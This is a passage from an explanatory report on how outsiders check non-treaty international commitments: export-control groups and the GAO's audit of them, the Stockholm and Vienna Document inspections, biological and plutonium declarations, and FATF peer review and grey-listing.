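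The halibut quota scores better than the driftnet moratorium, but the moratorium changed far more. This is partly because the test measures how well outsiders can check a promise, not whether a party can drop it, and the EU was free to drop the halibut quota. The moratorium had no designated checker, but this mattered less than it would have for most promises because the high seas are open to everyone and the United States, Canada and Japan had aircraft and ships to send. An outsider can board a private boat only with the owner's consent or a government's order. The tuna captains accepted observers because a boat without one could not get a dolphin limit, and their governments agreed because they wanted to sell tuna to the United States.

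## How do voluntary export-control groups check their own members?

Members of the voluntary export-control groups check one another mainly by sharing notices of the sales they refuse and by protesting when intelligence reveals a suspicious sale. No inspector visits a member, and each government keeps its own licensing files. Outsiders can check whether a country has put the agreed lists of goods into law, since laws are public, but they can't see most of the decisions about who may buy those goods.

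### Four groups without inspectors

The main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Australia Group followed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, as more countries built ballistic missiles. In 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western states had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc.

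The table gives the numbers of participants that Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, counted in December 2019.

| Group | Goods | Participants | Russia a member? | China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 43 | No | No |
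| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, large drones and their parts | 35 | Yes | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms, and goods with both civilian and military uses | 42 | Yes | No |

Under CoCom, a member generally needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc, so any member could block a sale. In its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each government decides on its own sales, and the consensus rule instead lets any member block a new control.

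The groups are supposed to admit only countries that already enforce export controls, but they have made exceptions. American officials told GAO that Argentina, Belarus and Russia did not have effective systems when they joined. Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no controls on goods with both civilian and military uses until June 2000. Some officials thought it was better to admit a country like Russia so that the other members could influence it. They may be right, but admission also gives each such country a veto over the group's decisions.

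### One steel vessel, from list to licence

The Australia Group controls steel reaction vessels that hold between 100 and 20,000 litres and have a lining of glass or another material that resists corrosion. Drug companies mix chemicals in them every day, and a government could use the same vessel to make nerve agent. A vessel of this kind passes through six steps:

1. *Listing.* A government proposes the item, technical experts discuss it, and every member has to agree. Brockmann found that a change to a list often takes two to four years.
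2. *National law.* Each member copies the entry into its own rules. In the European Union's list the vessel is item 2B350, and the 3 shows that the entry came from the Australia Group.
3. *Application.* A manufacturer that wants to export the vessel tells its government who the buyer is and what the vessel is for. Officials compare this with what they know about front companies and weapons programmes.
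4. *Refusal.* If the risk looks too high, the government refuses the licence.
5. *Notice.* The government tells the other members about the refusal, so that the buyer can't simply try the next country.
6. *No undercutting.* Another member that receives a similar application is expected to consult the government that refused before it approves the sale.

After consulting the other members, a member can still approve a sale they have refused. The Wassenaar Arrangement requires even less, since a member only has to inform the others after making such a sale.

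The process has a gap after the last step, because Australia Group members don't report the licences they approve. If Country A refuses to sell the vessel to a trading company and Country B then approves the sale without asking, Country A won't learn of it from the group. The nuclear and missile groups didn't collect this information either when GAO examined them. Wassenaar did collect approvals for its more sensitive goods, but only every six months and in totals too broad to reveal such an undercut. A State Department official told the auditors that the groups didn't need this information because members were "self-policing". In the detection formula, the chance of catching an undercut therefore depends almost entirely on spies, tip-offs and luck.

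Outsiders can check the second step quite well. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), for example, binds every member state directly and prints the whole dual-use list, with technical definitions, in 251 pages. The EU also publishes the extra controls that individual member states adopt. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that other member states can then require licences for the same items.

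Published rules also show delays. Wassenaar changed its lists in December 2000. The EU adopted the changes within three months, but the United States took fifteen months to adopt all of them. The groups had set no deadline, so neither broke a promise. In 2002, only the Australia Group tried to find out whether its members had adopted the latest list.

Members can agree on a control list and still apply it differently. In the early 2000s Wassenaar's threshold for computers was 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The United States used the same threshold but exempted most sales below a much higher limit. In 2002 it raised that limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS for buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia. Other members accused it of acting alone. Eight months later the group raised its own threshold to 190,000.

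Licensing decisions are much harder to check. Governments publish totals, but a total can't show whether a particular glass-lined vessel went to a drug company or to an army. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), for example, says that EU countries authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024. Prosecutions reveal some illegal exports, but mostly by companies that evaded the rules, and a government that approved a reckless sale has no reason to prosecute anyone for it.

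There are decent reasons to keep export refusals and approvals secret. A published refusal could reveal to a weapons buyer which of its front companies had been exposed, and approvals contain commercial secrets. These reasons apply less to sharing approvals confidentially with other members, which the United States proposed to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2002.

### What the American auditors found

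Between August 2001 and September 2002, GAO tried to find out whether the notices worked. Its staff examined refusal notices from all four groups and approval notices from Wassenaar. They also interviewed officials from eight other governments and met the groups' representatives in Vienna, Paris and Canberra.

Their best-known finding was that their own country, the United States, had refused 27 licences from 1996 onwards for goods on the Australia Group's list and reported none of the refusals to the group. The buyers were in countries such as China, India and Syria, and 15 of the licences were for chemicals that could be turned into toxic agents. The State Department replied that it didn't have to report the refusals because the government had made them for reasons unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. The group's secretariat disagreed. The department's own papers showed that officials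 had reviewed 13 of the 27 cases for those weapons concerns, and the department could not explain why nobody had reported those refusals.

The auditors could compare American notices with American licensing files, but they could not see other countries' files, so they could only look for suspicious patterns in those countries' notices. Three countries had filed 66 per cent of the 951 notices, and the other 38 had filed about 320 between them. Depending on the group, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a refusal.

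A country that reports no export refusals may have received few applications, approved them all, or refused some without reporting it, as the United States did. Australia, France and Japan informally discouraged exporters from applying when a refusal was likely, which can stop a sale but leaves nothing to report. A low count of refusals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reason for it.

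Members were also slow to share notices. The chair of one group said a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to find another supplier. Wassenaar was the only group with deadlines, and its members met them about 36 per cent of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because its secretariat objected that any analysis would be flawed until it had finished entering the notices into a new database. The missile and chemical groups still delivered notices on paper. When the auditors asked for some of these, State Department staff took six months to produce them, partly because they had to search through drawers.

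The auditors learned little about protests between governments. The State Department gave them about 100 diplomatic notes from 1998 to 2002 on questionable exports. Officials elsewhere in the government estimated that the United States had sent about 100 to members of the missile regime in 2001 alone. The department could not say how many notes it had sent in total, or whether the sale had stopped in each case. It also declined to show the auditors its draft reports on other countries' compliance.

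The State Department maintained that the review had found no shortcoming that affected the spread of weapons. The auditors replied that nobody kept the records needed to establish this. The review did not find a weapons programme that got what it wanted because a notice was late or missing, but it could not have found one from the groups' own records.

Brockmann, who interviewed twelve current and former delegates and officials, reports that secure electronic systems have solved part of this problem since 2002. The delegates also said governments still hold back information they don't want every member to see, but share it privately with close allies.

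### Nuclear sales in plain sight

Most of the groups' rules leave each government to judge when to refuse a sale, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group has a firmer one. Since 1992 its members have agreed not to supply reactors or fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect all of that country's nuclear facilities. The group has no inspectors of its own, so this rule relies on the IAEA's. Outsiders can look up whether a country has accepted full inspections, and they are likely to notice if it receives a reactor.

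In December 2000, 32 of the 34 members at a special meeting declared that a planned Russian shipment of fuel to India's Tarapur power station would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. India has nuclear weapons and did not accept full inspections, although the IAEA did inspect Tarapur itself. Russia said that an exception for safety covered the sale, and it shipped the fuel in January 2001. GAO reports that several governments sent protests and that the State Department publicly condemned the sale. The group was almost certain to detect the sale but had no penalty to impose. In 2006 Russia agreed to supply Tarapur with more fuel, again citing safety.

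The group changed the rule for India two years later. The United States wanted to sell India civilian nuclear technology and treat it as a strategic partner. A first meeting in August 2008 failed when several smaller members, among them Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, asked for stricter conditions. After intense American lobbying, all members agreed on 6 September to an exemption, which brought sales like the one 32 members had condemned in 2000 within the group's guidelines. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

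Defenders of the exemption say India had kept its own technology under good control and was never going to give up its weapons, so inspections at more of its reactors were a real gain. Critics reply that the group was founded because of India's bomb and then made its largest exception for India. They also argue that imported fuel for power stations freed India's scarce uranium for weapons. India's commitment to accept inspections is checkable, since the IAEA carries them out. Its halt to testing is also easy to check, because seismometers would detect most tests. However, the group did not specify in its decision that a test would automatically end the exemption.

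The exemption also made it harder to object to China's reactor sales to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state that does not accept full inspections. When China joined the group in 2004, it was already committed to building a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. It later built two more there, saying an agreement made before it joined covered them. The United States and others disputed this because China had not mentioned those reactors when it joined. Chinese companies went on to build two much larger reactors near Karachi and began a fifth at Chashma in 2024. IAEA inspectors have access to these plants, so the sales are less alarming than a secret transfer would be, but the group did not stop any of them even though other members could see them all.

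When India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, China was among the members that withheld consent. The consensus rule kept India out, even though the group had already agreed to trade with it. Determined American lobbying had overcome the reluctance of small states in 2008, but it did not persuade China.

### Did the missile regime stop Condor II?

The best case for the groups is the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing in the 1980s to carry about 500 kilograms roughly 1,000 kilometres. Egypt was a partner, Iraq helped to pay for it, and companies in western Europe supplied much of the technology. The missile fell into the new missile regime's strictest category, which includes rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members agreed to export such systems only rarely, and never to export the factories that make them.

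Egypt left the project around 1989. Argentina announced the project's cancellation in 1991 and joined the regime two years later. State Department officials told GAO that the regime had helped end missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan.

The timing and mechanism both fit, because Condor II depended on imported parts and expertise and was vulnerable once European governments tightened their controls. But in 1988 American customs officers also broke up an attempt to smuggle missile materials from California to Egypt. Argentina was in an economic crisis, had returned to civilian rule, and under President Carlos Menem wanted better relations with the United States. American pressure might have ended the programme without any export-control group, although it probably helped that other suppliers had agreed not to step in.

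North Korea, a supplier outside the regime, built its own missiles from Soviet designs and sold missiles and technology to Iran and others, including Egypt after Condor II had ended. Experts whom GAO consulted thought the regime might still have slowed programmes in Iran, India and Pakistan, which is plausible but hard to test. GAO also found that neither the groups nor the governments it contacted had set criteria for judging effectiveness, though those governments asserted that the groups were effective.

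Brockmann defends the groups on more modest grounds. Export controls make a weapons programme slower, more expensive and easier to notice, which gives other governments time to try sanctions or a deal, but they were never meant to stop a determined state on their own. Licensing also shows officials where sensitive goods are going, even when they approve every sale. Many countries outside the groups have adopted their lists too. In 2004, the binding Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to have export controls. This made the groups' lists the obvious model for a country that had to write its own, though it did not turn their guidelines into international law.

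Developing countries have complained from the start that the groups are closed clubs that keep technology from the poor. American critics have usually worried that members such as Russia sell too freely. Both complaints are hard to settle while licensing decisions remain secret. The lists are easier to defend than the notices, since anyone can see that dozens of national laws use them.

### Wassenaar since 2022

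Russia belongs to three of the four groups. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many other members tried to cut it off from advanced technology while still sharing decisions with it in these groups. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says that Russia was reported to be hampering new controls in all three and to have blocked important ones on emerging technologies in Wassenaar. Its sources for this were outside experts, notably Kevin Wolf, an American lawyer who had testified to the US Senate. The groups' meetings are confidential, so the public depends on accounts like these to learn which members objected to which proposals.

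Despite the deadlock, members could still agree on some changes, but not on several that most of them considered urgent. The European Commission (2025) described the groups' 2024 changes as "restricted in number" and blamed Russia's behaviour. In 2025, Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the nuclear group all made decisions that the EU then copied into its list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

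The most contested items were quantum computers and the machines that make advanced chips, and governments that wanted to control them began to do so without Wassenaar's agreement. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and Japan adopted controls on chipmaking equipment in May 2023. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU countries that adopted national lists: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. These lists could differ in wording and coverage, so a machine might need a licence in one EU country but not in another.

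These separate measures gradually became a coalition. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department adopted controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other technologies that had "reached broad technical agreement among our international partners" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies*, 2024). The rule required a licence for exports to any country but made an exception for partners with comparable controls. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* calls this a new regime among a limited group of states.

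That exception gives the coalition a check that Wassenaar lacks. A government that wants easier access to American technology has to put matching controls into law, and American officials can read the law before they grant the exception. They could also withdraw it if the controls lapsed. Access to the American market played a similar role in the tuna agreement. But the check covers only the text of the law. A partner could pass matching controls and then approve nearly every export application, and the exception alone would not reveal it.

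The EU took longer to join because of its own rules. Apart from a narrow power over surveillance technology, it could add items to its common list only to carry out international commitments, and Russia's veto was preventing new ones. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control extra items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these as international commitments and used its existing power to write the controls into law, although Wassenaar as a whole had not agreed to them.

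The new entries on the EU's dual-use list took effect in November 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025), they included quantum computers and equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. The EU gave them numbers in the 500s, separate from the numbers it uses for each of the four groups, so readers can see which controls came from outside the usual process. Britain prepared a similar update for December.

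The EU used the same route again in 2026 to add more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to its control list, and the updated list took effect on 20 November (AEB, *Check your material master*, 2026). A licence to export such a chip still provides little information about where the chip will be a year later.

The coalition got around the veto by leaving out Russia, which had used it. This works as long as the members make things that others can't easily replace. A few firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the market for the most advanced chipmaking equipment, so their governments can restrict it effectively without Russia. They would have much less success with a product that Chinese companies also sell. China has meanwhile adopted its own export controls on gallium, germanium and graphite, which Western manufacturers need.

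## When have states accepted inspection or outside review without a treaty?

In September 1986 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries agreed by consensus, without a treaty, to admit one another's military inspectors within 36 hours of a request. That agreement (the Stockholm Document) and its successor, the Vienna Document, gave outsiders far more access than the export-control groups do, though they did not restrain Russia before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments have also accepted outside review of their defences against money laundering, where a poor result can deter banks and investors. Voluntary declarations about biological laboratories and plutonium, which come with no inspections, have achieved much less.

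### Thirty-six hours' notice

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops, though on Soviet territory this applied only within 250 kilometres of the European border. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary. According to a history in the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, the next round of talks opened in 1984, and negotiators spent eighteen months debating whether to adopt general declarations, as the Soviet Union wanted, or concrete measures, as NATO wanted. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection only in the late summer of 1986. The negotiators then stopped the conference clock on 19 September, their deadline, and finished three days later.

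The inspection rules are in the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). (The OSCE, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, grew out of these talks and now has 57 participating states.) An inspection went as follows:

1. A government that doubted another's compliance named an area to inspect and gave its reasons. The other government could dispute the reasons, but that could not delay the inspection.
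2. The receiving government had to agree within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours of the request.
3. Up to four inspectors had 48 hours in the area, on the ground, in the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars.
4. The inspecting government sent its report to every participating state.

No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. This quota made the intrusion predictable, but a country could cheat by having its allies use up its three inspections with friendly visits. The negotiators seem to have anticipated this, because they added a statement that nobody would exploit alliance membership to get around the system.

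Inspectors could not enter defence installations, ships, aircraft or military vehicles. This restriction eased the trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors only needed to see how many troops and tanks were in the field. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that negotiators spent many hours ensuring that inspectors in the air could go where they wanted. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

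The Vienna Document of 1990 kept these measures and added a yearly exchange of data on each country's forces. Governments have revised it four times, most recently in 2011.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before an exercise | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
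| Size that requires observers | None; invitations were voluntary | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, with separate limits for equipment |
| Inspections a country must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus evaluation visits |

Landings from the sea and parachute drops had lower thresholds. Under the Stockholm Document, governments also could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless they had announced it by November of the previous year. For exercises with more than 75,000 troops, the deadline was a year earlier.

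Evaluation visits check the yearly data. If a government reports that a regiment has 31 tanks, visitors can go to its base and count them. Each country has to accept one visit a year for every sixty units it reports, up to fifteen visits. The encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document* gives an average of about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012. Most were routine, so a state could request an inspection without making an accusation.

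These promises meet all five parts of the test, yet the Stockholm Document describes its measures as only "politically binding". It is harder to tell how much they changed military behaviour. Armies in Europe held fewer huge exercises after 1986, but the Cold War was ending and governments were cutting their forces anyway. The inspections are a better sign of depth, because the Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its soil for decades and is unlikely to have started admitting them without an agreement.

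### How to stay under 13,000

The rules count the troops in a single exercise under a single operational command. A government that wants to exercise 35,000 troops at once could therefore run four exercises of 8,750 under separate commanders. None would reach the 9,000-troop threshold, so the government would not have to notify anyone or invite observers. Inspectors could still visit, but they would have to show that the four exercises were really one.

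Western governments accused Russia of avoiding mandatory observation of its Zapad ("West") exercises with Belarus. In 2017 the two countries announced about 12,700 troops, just below the level at which they must invite observers. Western estimates ranged from about 40,000 to 100,000, depending on which simultaneous drills analysts included. Belarus invited some observers anyway, but they saw only the part of the exercise on its territory.

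A government can also call an exercise without warning its own troops. The Stockholm negotiators exempted such exercises from the 42 days' notice because an army can't test its readiness if everyone knows the date. The government has to notify the others only when the exercise begins, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. On 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, and the next day armed men seized Crimea's parliament.

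Another exemption is geographic, since the Vienna Document covers Russia only as far east as the Urals. In 2018 Russia announced an exercise of 300,000 troops, mostly in Siberia and the Far East, where the document did not require it to notify the other governments.

All these gaps had fairly obvious remedies, such as lower thresholds, larger inspection quotas and observers at snap exercises. Parliamentarians from OSCE countries were already considering a call for lower thresholds in 2012 (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information*, 2012). But every change needed consensus. Simonet (2022), in *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)*, calls the 2011 revision "cosmetic" and reports that special sessions to reissue the document failed in 2016 and 2021, although a large majority of participating states had sponsored a joint proposal.

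*The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a study from a Russian think tank, explains that Russia would not revise the document separately from a wider settlement with NATO. Russia considers the existing rules lopsided because they leave out naval forces and American missile defence bases, and reveal too little about NATO troops who rotate through eastern Europe. Shakirov still recommends that Russia be more open about its snap exercises and hold major ones with full observation, which it could have done without anyone's agreement.

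### Russia and the Vienna Document since 2014

Governments used the document heavily when Russia moved against Ukraine in 2014. By the end of October that year, Shakirov reports, 27 countries had taken part in 19 verification activities in Ukraine, and 11 countries had taken part in five in Russia. But inspectors could not reach Crimea, where access mattered most. Ukraine invited foreign officers to visit in March 2014, and unidentified armed men turned them back each time they tried to enter. Shakirov quotes the analyst Johan Engvall, who called the document a "fair-weather" tool, too weak for a severe crisis.

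Under the document's procedure for such crises, a government worried by unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, then call a meeting with the country concerned, and finally call a meeting of all participating states. Ukraine used the procedure in April 2021, when Russian forces gathered near its border, but Russia did not attend the meeting. Governments used it twice in February 2022, and special meetings of all participating states proposed ways to calm the situation, according to the OSCE's *Annual Report 2022* (2026). Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

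According to the U.S. State Department (2025), Russia did not take part in the procedure that Ukraine had started. The department also says that Belarus did not give accurate and timely notice of the Russian forces massing on its territory or invite observers from all participating states, and that it did not respond in good faith when the Baltic states asked how many troops were near the Ukrainian border and when they would leave.

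Newspapers published satellite photographs of the Russian camps for months before the invasion, and Russia's silence was itself a warning. In the detection formula, the chance of being caught was therefore close to 1, but Russia had little to lose from being caught breaking the Vienna Document compared with what it hoped to gain from the war.

The system then broke down in stages. Russia last provided its yearly military data in December 2021. Several countries stopped carrying out their commitments towards Russia because of the invasion, and Russia cited this in January 2024 when it announced that it would provide no data for that year. Russia had also paused inspections during the Covid pandemic. It still officially maintained the pause at the end of 2024, and no country asked to inspect Russian territory that year. The Stockholm text had a provision for inspections prevented by force majeure,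 but it set no limit on how long a government could rely on it.

The other governments could not easily repair the damage, because the OSCE body responsible for the document also works by consensus. The OSCE's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) records that one unnamed participating state regularly blocked that body's meetings in mid-2024, even when the agenda had only standing items. Members also failed to agree to hold many of the yearly review meetings.

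Much of the data exchange has survived. The OSCE described participation in 2024 as still high, though some governments withheld their data from everyone or from particular countries. Some non-compliance predates the war. The State Department reports that Uzbekistan last submitted its military data in 2003, Kyrgyzstan in 2014 and Armenia in 2019. Turkmenistan has resumed submitting its reports and accepted every inspection in 2024. The American government publishes these findings, but the inspection reports themselves go only to governments.

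In September 2025 American officers watched part of the Zapad exercise in Belarus, after Belarus invited foreign observers. Belarus had moved much of the exercise away from its western border and said about 7,000 troops were taking part on its territory. Putin put the total, including troops in Russia, at 100,000.

A treaty would probably not have done better than the Vienna Document. Russia suspended its participation in the binding treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. It also halted inspections under New START, a binding nuclear treaty, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Both treaties had more intrusive inspections than the Vienna Document.

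The need for consensus did more harm where inspectors could stay only if every state kept agreeing. In March 2014 all 57 OSCE states agreed to send civilian monitors to Ukraine. The mission grew to almost 1,300 people, who carried out nearly 18,000 patrols in 2021 and published daily reports. In the week before the invasion they saw three times as many banned heavy weapons near the front line. But the mission had a fixed term and ended on 31 March 2022 because Russia did not agree to an extension. Russia could remove these monitors just by withholding its consent, whereas it had to break its promises to keep out inspectors under the Vienna Document, which has no expiry date.

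### Biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty, but it has no inspectors. In 1986, its members agreed to supplement it with yearly declarations called confidence-building measures. Governments are supposed to report their high-security laboratories, defensive research programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and any past weapons programmes. The forms are due each April, and there is no penalty for failing to submit one.

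Fewer than twenty governments took part in the first round, in 1987. In recent years, a little over half of the roughly 185 members have taken part. Only about a third of those make their forms public, so an outsider can see current declarations from fewer than one member in four. Other governments can read the rest, but nobody is assigned to check whether any of the declarations are true.

The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Defectors revealed the programme, and Russia admitted its existence in 1992. Nobody checked the declarations, so a government hiding a weapons factory had little reason to declare it. Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to detect the programme to this lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting.

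In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in a joint statement, without a treaty, to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites. British and American experts visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The process broke down over access to military laboratories, which mattered most in Russia's case. According to the State Department, facilities linked to the Soviet programme are still closed to outsiders, and Russia still has an offensive programme.

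Members also spent years negotiating a binding system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its biotechnology companies' commercial secrets. Since then a few countries, including France and Germany, have invited foreign experts to visit their laboratories. These visits are useful practice for running inspections, but countries with nothing to hide are the most likely to volunteer.

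The declarations give officials a list of normal activity against which a new building or programme might stand out, and a false statement in them can be exposed later. Both uses require someone to compare the declarations with other evidence, such as scientific papers or satellite images, and few governments have put much effort into that.

### Plutonium declarations

The plutonium declarations were better publicized but no better enforced. In 1997 nine countries with civilian plutonium industries or stocks agreed on guidelines for managing the material: Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Power companies can extract plutonium from used reactor fuel to make new fuel, but a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. Each government promised to tell the IAEA every year how much separated civilian plutonium it held, and to estimate how much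 remained in used fuel. The agency publishes the figures but does not check them under these guidelines, though its inspectors check the material itself in countries such as Japan.

Outsiders can sometimes catch a mistake because the figures are public and follow a standard form. In 2014 it emerged that Japan had left about 640 kilograms of plutonium out of its declarations for the two previous years. It was in fresh fuel that a power company had loaded into a reactor, which then stayed shut after the Fukushima disaster. Officials had stopped counting the plutonium as unused because it was inside a reactor. The IAEA already knew where it was, so none was missing, but the published total was misleading.

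China stopped declaring its plutonium after reporting 40.9 kilograms of separated plutonium for the end of 2016, a tiny amount compared with the tens of tonnes in France, Britain or Japan. The missing declarations matter because China was building fast reactors and plants to separate plutonium from used fuel, and it later began to expand its nuclear arsenal. American officials and independent researchers have asked China to resume, but it has faced no tangible consequences for refusing.

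China's conduct shows how weak the promise was. China declared its plutonium for two decades while it had very little, then stopped around the time the figures might have become informative. Outsiders could easily see that it had stopped, but could not tell from this how much plutonium it had.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The most effective outside review without a treaty has come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering and added terrorist financing to its remit after the attacks of September 2001. It has about forty members and works with nine regional bodies, so its standards reach more than 200 countries and territories. The standards are forty recommendations that are not legally binding, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and making it a crime to finance terrorists.

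Governments in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluate one another in turn. A team of officials from other countries reads the laws and statistics, then visits for about two weeks to question ministries, police, prosecutors and banks. The team grades the country's laws against each of the FATF's forty recommendations and its results in eleven areas, such as whether investigators confiscate criminals' money. All the members discuss the report, and the FATF publishes it.

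A country with bad enough grades gets time to improve. If it doesn't, the members may put it on the so-called grey list, with an agreed action plan and deadlines. The black list is for the worst cases, and by late 2025 it held North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Members decide by consensus, but one objector can't always block a decision. In February 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first opposed putting Pakistan on the grey list. According to press reports at the time, it took at least three objectors to stop a listing, so Turkey couldn't block it alone after the other two dropped their objections.

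Pakistan joined the list that June with a plan of 27 actions, and the members later added seven more. It passed new laws, and its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. They also convicted Sajid Mir, whom India and the United States wanted over the 2008 Mumbai attacks and whom Pakistani officials had described as dead. A FATF team visited in 2022 to check that the reforms were real, and Pakistan left the list that October, about three years after its first deadline. Pakistan was also seeking loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and better relations with the United States, so the list was not the only pressure on it.

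The FATF asks for sanctions only against countries on its black list, but the grey list also harms countries because others act on it. Banks enter the list into the software that rates their customers' risk, and may then ask for more paperwork, charge more or close accounts. The European Union has its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the FATF's, and EU law requires banks to make extra checks on transactions involving those countries. A FATF listing can therefore lead to legal duties in places where the listed country does business, even though the FATF's decisions are not binding.

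Estimates of the damage from grey-listing vary. In a 2021 IMF paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. That effect is very large, and some of it may reflect other troubles in the listed countries. An earlier study of international bank payments, by Matthew Collin and colleagues, found a milder effect. The number of payments that listed countries received fell by up to 10 per cent, and the number they sent did not change.

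### Does listing change laws, or only laws?

The political scientist Julia Morse tested whether this pressure works in a 2019 article, "Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing". She used survival analysis, which compares how long different groups take to reach an event, and found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard sooner than unlisted ones. She argues that banks and investors were an important reason.

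This comparison is vulnerable to selection bias because the FATF lists countries with weak laws, which also have the most room to improve. The rules at the time reduce this problem a little. A country came up for review if it received one of the two lowest grades on at least ten of sixteen priority recommendations, but the FATF could pass over countries with small financial sectors, so some countries with equally poor grades stayed off the list. These countries differed from the listed ones in other ways, notably size, so the comparison supports Morse's conclusion but doesn't prove it. The FATF's own count also supports the conclusion. By early 2022, it had publicly identified 98 countries, and 72 of them had made the reforms it asked for and left the process.

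New laws are easy to observe, so they are a convenient measure for researchers and for governments that want to get off a list. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But 97 per cent of the countries it had assessed received one of the two lowest grades for how well their banks and other firms prevented money laundering in practice.

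Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran an experiment to test whether firms follow the FATF's standards in practice. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, which criminals use to hide money, and sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms that sell such companies in 182 countries. The standards require these firms to identify the real owner. Almost half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent did not ask for any. Firms in rich countries such as the United States did worse than firms in the tax havens that the FATF had once put on its lists. Mentioning the international rules in the email did not make the firms more careful.

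The United States, the country that foreign banks can least easily avoid, has never been on either FATF list. In 2016 the FATF gave it the lowest grade for identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the grade in March 2024 because of it. A year later the Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement. Russia has also stayed off both lists. The FATF suspended its membership in 2023, but members could not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist it.

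The FATF's lists can also do harm. Some banks stop serving poor countries because checking customers there costs more than the business is worth, and this can keep migrants from sending money home. Some governments have cited the FATF's standards to justify restrictions on charities and critics. Market penalties are hard to target and may hurt people who had no say in the broken commitment.

### Access, quotas, publicity and cost

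| Arrangement | Can outsiders look for themselves? | Who sees the results? | What does a bad result cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm and Vienna Documents | Yes, up to a yearly quota | All participating governments | Protests, and possibly the loss of other countries' data |
| Biological declarations | No | Member governments; the public sees a minority | Almost nothing |
| Plutonium declarations | No, except under separate IAEA inspections | Everyone | Almost nothing |
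| FATF evaluations | Yes, in a visit to each country in turn | Everyone | Wary banks and investors, if the country is listed |

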